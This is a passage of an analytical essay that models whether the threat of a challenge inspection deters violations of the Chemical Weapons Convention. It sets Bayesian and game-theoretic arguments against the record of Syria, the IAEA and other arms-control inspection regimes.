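For a state that obeys the treaty, a challenge inspection would mainly mean expense, disruption and some risk to unrelated secrets. States with many secret military sites have the most to lose. They also tend to have the satellites and agents that could supply evidence for a request, so the governments best able to accuse others may be among the most reluctant to allow inspectors into their own sites.

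Governments also fear that an inspection that finds nothing will clear a guilty state. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that an empty result in Syria would give Russia "ammunition" to discredit the OPCW. How much an empty result should reassure anyone depends on how good the search was:

suspicion afterwards = s × (1 − d) / [s × (1 − d) + (1 − s)]

Here s is the government's suspicion before the inspection, and d is the chance that inspectors would find a violation if there was one. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a depot contains chemical shells. Inspectors who open ten of its 40 bunkers have a 44% chance of finding the shells if they are there, as in the earlier example. If they find nothing, the government should still be 69% sure. If they open 27 bunkers, the chance rises to 90%, and the government should be only 29% sure after they find nothing.

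If a weak search finds nothing, that is only slight evidence of innocence, but the accused government can present the report as proof. Greengarden answers that the treaty sets no limit on the number of challenge inspections, so the accuser can ask again when it has new information. This is legally correct, but a second request would be harder to defend politically after the first inspection had found nothing. Syria's later record supports both the worry and the answer, since its government had hidden much of its programme.

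The fear of damaging the procedure itself is harder to test, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought one or two a year would be healthy, since a single failure would then matter less. Some wanted governments to lower the threshold for a request, but they expected many member states to object. The first government to make a request takes most of the political risk, while all members share the benefit of making such inspections normal, so each has a reason to let another go first.

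Easier alternatives explain a lot when the accuser is also the victim. Britain wanted laboratories to confirm a poison found on its own soil, and a technical assistance visit did that without a vote, a perimeter dispute or Russian consent. Ukraine has used such visits for the same purpose. They are no help in finding a secret factory in another country. The 2013 provision was designed for that and had an easier procedure than a challenge inspection. Governments did not use it either, so procedural difficulty is only part of the explanation.

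The workshop had advised governments to discuss minor concerns privately and to request a challenge inspection for serious violations, such as making chemical weapons. Governments instead responded to violations in Syria, some of the gravest in the treaty's history, with missions that needed the Syrian government's permission.

States also had reason to doubt that a successful inspection would lead to punishment. By the end of 2017, the Joint Investigative Mechanism had blamed Syria for a sarin attack, Russia had used its veto to end the mechanism, and the Executive Council had received rival draft decisions and failed to agree on a response. If inspectors had found sarin at Barzah in April 2018, they would have reported to the same divided Council. The Council did pass a decision against Syria in July 2020, with 29 votes when it needed 28, but a government considering an inspection request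 in 2018 could not have counted on that.

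## How the threat of inspection deters, and when it stops deterring

A government planning a secret nerve-agent plant has to guess whether inspectors would issue a damning report and whether other states would then punish it. For inspectors to issue that report, another state would have to request an inspection, and the inspectors would have to get in and find the evidence before the government removed it. If any of these steps fails, the government escapes punishment by this route.

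### From suspicion to punishment

Each step has a probability, assuming that the steps before it have succeeded:

- r is the chance that a state requests an inspection;
- a is the chance that the inspectors get access in time;
- d is the chance that they detect the violation;
- e is the chance that serious consequences follow.

The violator's overall risk of punishment, q, is the product of the four:

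q = r × a × d × e

Suppose the government puts a at 80% and the other three factors at 50% each. Then q is 10%, so it expects to escape nine times in ten, even though no single step looks hopeless. Doubling any one factor doubles q. If any factor is zero, q is zero, so better-trained inspectors do not deter anyone if nobody will ever ask for an inspection.

Whether a 10% risk is enough depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from an undetected violation and L the loss if punishment follows, both compared with obeying the treaty. For simplicity, a violation that inspectors detect but nobody punishes also brings G. On average, then, a violation is worth (1 − q) × G − q × L, and obeying is worth zero. For a government that weighs the odds this way, the threat deters when

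q > G / (G + L)

Suppose a tram ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. A fare-dodger who meets no inspector is €3 better off than a passenger who pays, and one who is caught by an inspector is €57 worse off. Fare-dodging loses money on average once the chance of inspection exceeds 3 / (3 + 57), or 5%, so the company has to check more than one passenger in twenty.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived the same condition for a state bound by an arms control treaty, and gave the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example. His model uses a single probability of detection and assumes that detection always leads to punishment. That simplification suits a tram company, which employs the inspectors and collects the fines, but under the Convention different people control the steps that lead to detection and punishment.

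The stakes are much harder to measure for a government than for a passenger. If the harm from punishment would be 19 times the gain from the violation, the threshold is again 5%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. Inspections can only change the behaviour of governments between two extremes. A government that expects nerve agent to save it from defeat may have a threshold that no inspectorate could reach, and one with no use for the weapon does not need to be deterred.

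Deterrence depends on the would-be violator's own estimate of the chances of inspection and detection, and that estimate may be wrong. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, set out two conditions for deterrence in his chapter of Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. An inspection must be possible at any time, and the inspectors must have a real chance of detecting a violation.

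The treaty gives the host no right to refuse an inspection, but a would-be violator can find reasons to estimate *a* at well below 100%. In July 2020 the Executive Council ordered inspections at two Syrian sites linked to chemical attacks. Masterson reports in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* that Syria had still not let the inspectors in by February 2021. A 1998 US law lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada points out that using the law to refuse an inspection would breach the treaty, though the law itself does not. Lack of money can also lower *a*, and Deutsch reported in November 2026 that the OPCW might have to pause even its work on destroying munitions in Syria.

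Chemistry improves the inspectors' chance of detecting a violation. Asada quotes an arms control expert who thought modern equipment could find traces of a chemical agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If so, the five days a host may have to prepare would not be enough to remove the evidence from a production line. But the inspectors would still have to reach the right vessel, and the host can restrict access inside the site.

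The record on e is poor. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and Masterson reports that 46 states did not propose suspending its rights in the OPCW's decision-making bodies until the end of 2020.

The formula leaves out every other way a violator could be punished. Intelligence services can expose a programme without inspectors, and the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites without asking for a challenge inspection. A government may therefore obey the treaty even if r is close to zero. In that case, the threat of a challenge inspection would explain little of the government's compliance.

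### What inspection games add

So far the chance of an inspection has been a fixed number, but inspectors and violators react to each other. Game theorists have studied this interaction since the 1960s. Their work started with arms control and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). Dresher set out an early model in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and must choose which ones.

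Avenhaus uses ticket checks to show why some cheating persists. Suppose each check costs the tram company €1.50. If everybody pays, checks waste money and the company stops them. Passengers notice and stop paying, so checks become profitable and the company brings them back. Neither side can settle on one course of action, because the other would take advantage of it.

The only stable outcome is for each side to act randomly, at rates that give the other no reason to change. The company checks 5% of passengers, so a dodger's average fine equals the fare. Meanwhile, 2.5% of passengers dodge, so the average fine from a check (2.5% of €60) equals the check's cost of €1.50. Oddly, the share of dodgers depends on the cost of a check and the size of the fine, but not on the fare.

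In that mixture, fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests one possible reason is that the checks were not truly random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check them.

An inspector does better if it can make a binding promise about how likely an inspection is. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce this likelihood in advance, while the other side cannot openly threaten to cheat because it has already promised to obey. If the tram company commits to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers, even when everybody pays, then paying is always the cheaper choice and passengers stop dodging fares.

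The tram company gains almost nothing from this promise. It earns about €2.93 per passenger either way, because without the promise the fines make up for the lost fares. A treaty inspectorate collects no fines, and the treaty's members would still prefer no violation to one that inspectors catch, so they have much more to gain from such a promise.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives general formulas for inspections spread over time. Take the smallest case, in which an inspector has one inspection to use over two years and a state can violate at most once. Suppose that for the state the penalty equals the gain, and that for the inspector a violation he catches is half as bad as one he misses.

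In both versions of this game, the inspector uses his inspection in the first year with probability 1/3. If he cannot commit to those odds, the state violates in the first year with probability 2/3. If it does not violate then, it violates in the second year if the inspection has already been used. The total probability of a violation is therefore 7/9, or 78%.

If the inspector announces the same odds and lets a randomising device decide, the state obeys in the first year. (At exactly one in three it is indifferent, but the inspector could raise the odds slightly to make it prefer obeying.) It then violates only if the inspector has used up his inspection, which happens one time in three. This commitment cuts the chance of a violation from 78% to 33% without adding any inspections.

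In this game, an inspection deters only while the inspector still has it, which would be a good reason to save inspections if they were scarce. The Convention does not limit the number of challenge inspections. But money and diplomatic goodwill are limited, so there is still a weaker argument for saving inspections.

### Why no state can promise to ask

Routine inspections come fairly close to an announced strategy, because a weighted random draw chooses most of the factories to inspect. Von Stengel describes the ideal device for such a draw as a "roulette wheel" with odds that the other side can verify. The Technical Secretariat can inspect a factory without suspecting it or offending its government.

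Once a state requests a challenge inspection, it goes ahead almost automatically, but the treaty does not oblige any state to request one. The negotiators left that decision to individual governments.

The state that requests an inspection bears most of the burden, while every member shares any deterrent benefit. Suppose a request would impose a burden of 10 units on the requesting state and bring a benefit of 1 unit to each of 100 members, including that state. The benefits would total 100 units, but the requesting state would end up 9 units worse off, so no state would make the request.

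Some states care more than that, for instance because they border on the suspect. Even if the benefit to each exceeds the cost, they may wait for one another. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a request would bring each of n concerned states a benefit B and cost the one that asks C. A state that asks ends up with B − C. A state that waits gets B unless all the others wait too. If all of them choose at random with the same odds, neither choice can be better than the other, so the chance that all the others wait must equal C / B. It follows that

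chance that nobody asks = (C / B)^(n / (n − 1))

In the model, if the burden of requesting an inspection is half the benefit to each state, two concerned states both stay silent 25% of the time. With ten concerned states, this rises to 46%. The model leaves out communication between governments, which might let a close alliance agree on who should make the request. But a violator cannot assume that having many worried neighbours makes a request more likely.

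Timing makes the problem worse. Before a violation, every government wants a potential violator to believe that it will request an inspection. By the time it has to decide whether to request one, the threat has already failed to deter this violator. A request may still expose or disrupt the programme, but much of its benefit comes later, from deterring other governments, while the drawbacks are immediate.

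A group of states could try to bind itself by declaring, for example, that one of its members will request an inspection whenever a serious doubt stays unresolved for 90 days, and by drawing up a rota of who must make the request. This would raise r only if breaking the promise were more embarrassing than keeping it. A public rota might achieve that, because everyone would know whose turn it was.

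Asada suggested starting with an easier case, in which a state requests an inspection of a friendly country over some technical question. This would give the inspectors practice and might make the procedure less alarming. But a hostile government would learn little about r from it, because a state might be willing to challenge a friend and still never dare to challenge an enemy.

### What a would-be violator learns from silence

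Because no state can commit itself, a would-be violator has to estimate r from how states have behaved. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much silence can matter.

A government starts out 70% sure that other states are willing to use challenge inspections. It expects a request in half of all serious cases if they are willing, and in 2% if they are not. Its estimate of r is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.36. It puts a × d × e at 0.2 (for example, with a at 80% and d and e at 50% each), and its G / (G + L) is 0.05.

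At first q is 0.36 × 0.2, or about 7%. This is above the threshold of 5%, so the government obeys the treaty.

Then a serious suspicion arises about some other state, and nobody requests an inspection. Willing states would let half of such cases pass and unwilling states 98%, so the silence counts as evidence of unwillingness. After n such cases, Bayes' rule gives

belief that states are willing = 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.98ⁿ)

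| Serious cases passed over | Belief that states are willing | Estimate of r | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.36 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 0.28 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 38% | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 24% | 0.13 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.09 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.06 | 1.1% |

Deterrence fails after the second case. By the fifth, the risk of punishment has fallen to about 1%, even though the treaty, the inspectors and their equipment have not changed.

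The table counts cases, not years. If 28 years go by without a serious suspicion, willing and unwilling states behave the same way, so the government learns nothing and q stays at 7.1%. A long period without inspection requests therefore does no harm if nothing warranted one. But the Convention's members have let several public accusations pass without requesting an inspection, including those against Iran and Syria, though a would-be violator might not regard all of them as serious.

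The reason states stayed silent also matters, because the example treats each case as separate evidence. Five accusations against a single state with a powerful protector may all have gone unanswered for the same reason, and would then count for little more than one. After one case, q is still 5.6%, enough to deter a government that has no such protector. But a government that expects to keep its plant secret should start with a lower r, because the example assumes that other states will notice a violation.

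Masterson suggests that this kind of learning may have happened in Syria, where the lack of any precedent for challenge inspections may have led Assad's government to think it was unlikely to be punished for keeping and using chemical weapons. This is plausible, but she has no direct evidence of what Syrian officials thought. The government had also used sarin before Syria joined the treaty, so its reasons for using gas did not begin with the treaty's weak enforcement.

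In the model, a single request undoes most of the damage, because it is 25 times as likely to come from willing states as from unwilling ones. A request after five cases without one raises the belief that states are willing from 7% to 67% and raises q to 6.8%, as long as the inspection goes about as well as expected.

### Rare use or regular use

Governments have disagreed about how often to use challenge inspections. In 2000 Britain argued that the inspections would deter better if states used them regularly and visibly wherever there were significant concerns. India replied that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". Asada describes a broader split along the same lines between developed and developing countries.

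Those who favour restraint can argue that as long as nobody has seen a challenge inspection, a violator may overestimate its chance of detecting a violation. Tucker describes a mock inspection in Brazil that ran into an ordinary language problem. Some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. A real inspection that went wrong in this way would show every government this weakness.

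But the argument depends on would-be violators not knowing the limits of inspections. Tucker published the Brazilian story in 2002, along with the limits on sampling and the host's options for delay. A government that has staged its own trial inspections has seen some of these limits at first hand. The head of a secret weapons programme is probably less impressed by an untested inspectorate than the public is.

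Restraint also protects innocent states. Avenhaus extends his model to false alarms, in which a state that obeys the treaty suffers anyway. Let F be the average cost of false alarms to an obedient state, meaning their chance multiplied by their cost. The threat then deters only when

q > (G + F) / (G + L)

Suppose G is 1 and L is 19, and that an obedient state has a 10% chance of losing 5 to a frivolous challenge. F is then 0.5, and the threshold rises from 5% to 7.5%. A q of 7.1% was enough to deter cheating before, but no longer is. If states suffer almost as much for obeying as for cheating, they have less reason to obey. The Council's power to stop frivolous requests limits this danger.

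The first argument for regular use is that disuse makes inspections politically harder to request. According to Mathews, some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests a year in the treaty's early years. By 2002, participants in Tucker's workshop, who wanted one or two a year, thought nobody could still call challenge inspections a "normal" part of verification. The longer states go without requesting one, the more a request looks like an extraordinary accusation, and the less willing governments are to make it. In the formula, r therefore falls even if every government's suspicions stay the same.

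European military inspections developed in the opposite direction. Under a 1986 agreement, a state could request an inspection of another's military activities only if it doubted the other's compliance and gave its reasons. States made such requests so often that inspections became routine, and Asada thinks this is probably why a 1994 agreement dropped both conditions. States carried out 21 of these inspections in 1994. However, the activities they inspected were less sensitive than secret weapons plants, and the participants could revise a political agreement more easily than a treaty.

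Another way to encourage requests is to make them less confrontational. In 1989 Britain proposed an "ad hoc" inspection, which a state could request at any site without alleging a violation. Developing countries thought it too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. South Africa returned to the idea in 2000. It described a challenge inspection as a way of telling another state, "I am pretty sure you are cheating", and proposed a purely technical inspection for unanswered questions.

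The invented numbers from the previous example help show when each side is right. Suppose a state now makes the first request. If the inspectors do as well as expected, a × d × e stays at 0.2. If they do badly, outsiders lower their estimate of d from 50% to 20%, and a × d × e falls to 0.08.

| Serious cases passed over before | What happens now | q | Does it deter at a 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
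| None | No case arises and nobody asks | 7.1% | Yes |
| None | A state asks and the inspectors do as well as expected | 9.8% | Yes |
| None | A state asks and the inspectors do badly | 3.9% | No |
| Five | No case arises and nobody asks | 1.1% | No |
| Five | A state asks and the inspectors do as well as expected | 6.8% | Yes |
| Five | A state asks and the inspectors do badly | 2.7% | No |

With a clean record, the supporters of restraint have a point, because the threat already works. A request made only to test the procedure can add to q but might also destroy deterrence. The test is dangerous if outsiders greatly overrate the inspectors, but harmless if the inspectors are about as good as people think. With these numbers, deterrence survives the first request as long as a × d × e stays above about 0.10, half of what people believed before.

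When a serious case arises, however, states weaken the inspection power if they save it for a worse violation. In the example, two serious cases without an inspection request are enough to end deterrence.

After five cases in which no one requested an inspection, requesting one is clearly the better choice. Deterrence has already failed, so a poor inspection cannot destroy it. Even a poor inspection leaves q higher than silence does, because would-be violators learn that somebody is willing to request one. A humiliating failure might still make governments more reluctant to ask again, which the example does not account for. That risk is a good reason to choose the first case carefully and prepare for it well.

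Some would-be violators hold beliefs under which neither policy works. If a government puts e at 10% instead of 50%, a × d × e is 0.04. Even if an inspection request were certain, q would be 4%, still below the threshold. Masterson wants member states to set a precedent for challenge inspections, which would raise r, and to write down which rights a violator would lose, which could raise e. For this government, a precedent would deter only if the penalties also became more credible or more severe.

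## What the arms-control record shows about deterrence and reassurance

The probabilities in the model are invented. Few of them can be estimated from the historical record, because a government that gives up a secret programme for fear of inspectors has no reason to tell anyone.

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members doesn't show whether the treaty changes behaviour, because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want chemical weapons, and that five of those 20 join the treaty, along with 75 of the other 80. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, 5 of its 80 members (6%) will have a weapons programme, against 15 of the 20 non-members (75%). An analyst who compared the two percentages would credit the treaty with a large effect when it had none. The Chemical Weapons Convention presents the same difficulty, since only four states are outside it and one of them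 is North Korea, which many governments believe has a large chemical arsenal.

### What would count as evidence

Some observations would still help to tell deterrence from reassurance.

| Where to look | Favours deterrence | Favours reassurance | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections start or stop | Cheating falls when they start or rises when they stop | Cheating stays the same, but other states become more or less confident | Nothing changes |
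| Violations that come to light later | Violators had moved their work to places inspectors could not reach | Other states had disarmed or relaxed because they trusted the inspectors | Violators had taken no notice of the inspectors |
| Papers and witnesses from inside governments | Officials gave up a programme because they feared discovery | Officials dropped plans to arm because inspectors had vouched for a rival | Officials hardly mentioned inspections |

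The best evidence on deterrence would come from inside governments, and some exists for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Iraqi officials at first expected the inspections to be weak and brief. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in its *Comprehensive Report* (2004) that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. A former deputy head of the programme told the group that Saddam Hussein gave the order after an especially intrusive nuclear inspection that June.

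Inspections led Iraq to destroy weapons, which is about as close as the record comes to direct evidence of deterrence. But they did not reassure Iraq's enemies, because Iraq destroyed the weapons without inspectors present and could not later prove it. Other governments went on suspecting a hidden stockpile, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded.

Iraq also differs from the ordinary case under the Convention because it had just lost a war, was under sanctions, and already had inspectors in the country.

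### Syria under Assad

Syria is the hardest case for the view that inspections deter, because its government joined the Convention, admitted inspectors and went on using chemical weapons. When Syria joined in 2013, it declared 26 locations connected with its programme. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Secretariat has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

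The inspectors then spent ten years asking what the declaration had left out. In September 2024 they held their 28th round of consultations in Damascus, as the OPCW (2024) reported to its Executive Council. Progress had almost stopped by then. Switzerland complained to the UN Security Council that 19 issues remained open, only one fewer than in January 2023.

Pressure from other states did not help much either. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons it used in three attacks in March 2017, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things.

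In April 2021 the Conference took away Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before, but Assad's government evidently preferred losing its vote to giving fuller answers. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes the whole period as "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

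### Syria after Assad

Assad fell in December 2024, and inspectors began visiting suspected locations in March 2025. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples, but they had not yet visited most of the 100 or more suspected sites.

Assad's government had declared only four of the first 19 locations inspectors visited by January 2026, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). At one undeclared location, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

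The new government also gave the inspectors its predecessor's papers, starting with 34 sealed boxes in January 2026. Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council that by June the government had handed over more than 60,000 pages and facilitated 32 visits. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reported these figures.

The biggest find came in May 2026, when OPCW teams uncovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment, at several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).

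In June Syria declared one more production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. At the same meeting, the US representative described the munitions awaiting destruction as empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

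Inspectors identified more suspected production or weapons equipment in early November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Later that month, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, the Syrian state news agency reported in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

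In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the measures demanded in 2020, and as late as May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. But in November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights in the light of any progress made. That was a sensible way to treat a new government that was helping the inspectors, but Syria regained its rights because its government changed, not because the penalty had forced the old one to comply.

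### What the inspectors constrained and what they missed

The inspectors' clearest achievement in Syria was verifying the removal of the declared chemicals, which physically prevented the air force from using that stockpile in sarin attacks. Most later attacks used chlorine, which is easy to buy and much less deadly than sarin.

Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, however, so they must have kept some or made more. Fear of American air strikes may also explain why they did not use it more often. The removal of the declared stockpile is still strong evidence of operational value, but its effect on later attacks is harder to isolate.

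The evidence for deterrence is poor. Assad's government hid weapons from inspectors and kept using gas while they were asking about its declaration, but it kept the weapons away from the declared sites, where inspectors were most likely to go. This suggests that routine inspections influenced where the government hid its weapons, but that the possibility of a challenge inspection did not stop it from hiding them elsewhere.

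For years the Secretariat reported that it could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, so the inspectors did not give other governments false reassurance. Those governments knew something was missing, even if many did not know where it was.

The recent finds do not show that a challenge inspection would have exposed Assad. Inspectors now have his government's papers, the Syrian army's help and interviews with experts who worked on the programme, none of which a challenge team would have had in 2018.

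Evidence can disappear even when the host government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW, Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors later saw what may have been pieces of the cylinders there.

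Nobody yet knows how much Assad's government hid. By late May 2026 the Secretariat thought that at least four of the 20 locations it had visited might have to be declared. That is not a reliable basis for estimating about 20 among 100, because the visited locations are not a random sample and the teams have not finished their analysis. Israeli air strikes hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

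### Short-notice inspections in other treaties

Other arms control agreements also allow inspections at short notice, and states have used some of these powers far more often.

| Inspection power | Who can ask | Use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member state | No requests from 1997 to July 2025 | No inspections |
| Nuclear special inspection | Head of the nuclear inspectorate | Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993 | Romania invited it; North Korea refused |
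| Stockholm Document (1986) and its successors | Any participating state, within a quota | Routine by the 1990s, with 21 inspections in 1994 | States dropped the need to allege a violation |
| Conventional forces treaty (1990) | Any member state, within a quota | More than 4,000 inspections | Members destroyed over 50,000 weapons; Russia stopped taking part in 2007 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987) | Either side, within a quota | Up to 20 short-notice inspections a year by each side, falling to 10 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |
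| New START (2010) | Either side, within a quota | 328 inspections from 2011 to 2020 | Inspections stopped in the pandemic and never resumed |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | Any member state, once the treaty is in force | None; large exercises in 2008 and 2014 | The treaty is not in force |

### Nuclear special inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency's Director General can ask for a "special inspection" without a request from another state. Inspectors may then go beyond the places they routinely visit. If the state refuses access, the Board of Governors can demand it and, if necessary, report the state to the UN Security Council.

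The agency has used this power only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government, which had replaced the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, asked for a special inspection. The inspection revealed that Ceaușescu's government had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. A bomb contains several kilograms, but Romania should have declared even this small amount. As in Syria, inspectors uncovered the hidden activity with the help of a new government.

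North Korea was a much harder case. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples suggested several operations, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, where further samples could have helped settle the question. The United States supported the request with satellite images.

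In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the inspection never took place. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from making nuclear weapons. The agency's Board reported it to the UN Security Council in April. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994, but the freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

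Routine inspectors did well in North Korea, finding within months that the evidence contradicted the government's declaration. But the threat of being caught had not stopped the government from making a false declaration, and the demand for a special inspection did not get inspectors into the waste sites. Another government could have learned from the episode that refusing an inspection may lead to negotiations.

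In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the United States later identified as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that did not match the material Syria had declared. Syria refused further visits to the site. The agency never asked for a special inspection, although its Director General could have. In 2011 the Director General concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, and the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

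The IAEA's experience suggests that challenge inspections might still go largely unused if the inspectorate could start them. In half a century the IAEA has demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes only once. Letting the inspectorate start inspections would mean that no state had to volunteer as accuser, but the head of the inspectorate would still have to consider whether the inspected state would refuse and whether other governments would support the demand.

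The IAEA has had more success with a less accusatory power. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, in the states that accept it. Inspectors make more than a hundred of these visits under the protocol in a typical year.

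States can still resist inspections even when an agency requests them regularly. Iran kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of two locations in early 2020, but let them in later that year after the agency's Board of Governors called on it to cooperate. The inspectors found uranium particles at both. Despite Iran's initial refusal, the IAEA could request access without starting a crisis on the scale of the one with North Korea in 1993.

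### Inspections that became ordinary

The Stockholm Document of 1986 was an agreement among 35 states in Europe and North America to make surprise attacks less likely. Governments had to announce large military exercises. They also had to accept up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal, and let inspectors in within 36 hours of a request. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under the agreement.

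Military exercises did become smaller in the following years, but the Soviet Union was already cutting its forces under Mikhail Gorbachev, so inspections were at most part of the reason. The clearer change, which Asada described, was that requests for inspections became routine.

The Stockholm Document did not make war impossible. In February 2022 Ukraine used that document's successor to demand an explanation for the Russian troops on its borders. Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine called, and it invaded on 24 February. Satellite pictures had already shown the build-up, so a lack of information was not the main problem.

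The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and inspectors counted them at military bases at short notice. States had to accept inspections of declared sites. If they refused an inspection of an undeclared area, they had to offer reasonable assurance that it held no weapons covered by the treaty.

Members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons under the treaty, often with foreign inspectors watching. But they had already agreed to do this as the Cold War was ending. The inspections helped each state confirm that the others were keeping the bargain, so this record is mainly evidence of reassurance.

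One early dispute shows how hard it is to credit inspectors with a change in behaviour. Around the time it signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, the Soviet Union reassigned three army divisions to its navy and argued that their tanks did not count towards the treaty's limits. Other governments noticed the move through Soviet data and their own intelligence, and delayed ratification. Moscow backed down in June 1991, more than a year before regular inspections began.

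Russia stopped taking part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007 and left it in November 2023. Fifteen years of inspections had not led Russia to value them enough to keep taking part.

### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each could inspect the other's declared missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

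In 1987 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea, American officials realised what it would mean for their own secret sites and withdrew the proposal. Inspections became routine only at places both sides had agreed to show.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from 2008 onwards and left the treaty in 2019. This sequence is weak evidence that the end of inspections led Russia to cheat, because seven years passed between the last inspection and the first alleged test, and inspectors limited to declared sites might have missed the missile anyway.

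New START is a better test because its inspections stopped suddenly for a reason unrelated to cheating. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. By March 2020, just over nine years after the treaty took effect, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, so both had used practically their whole quota.

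The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections because of COVID-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, although it said it would keep to the limits. If inspections had been the main restraint on Russia, its deployed arsenal should have grown noticeably. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads and might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024, but had not gone far above it.

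However, the US government could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit. The interruption visibly reduced confidence but had little visible effect on the number of warheads. This suggests that inspections provided more reassurance than deterrence, but only for this kind of arsenal. Satellites can monitor missile silos and submarine bases without an inspector, whereas a small chemical laboratory may look like any other building.

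### An inspection power that states have only rehearsed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let its members request an inspection after a suspicious explosion. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China.

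Under the treaty, an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members, the opposite of the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule.

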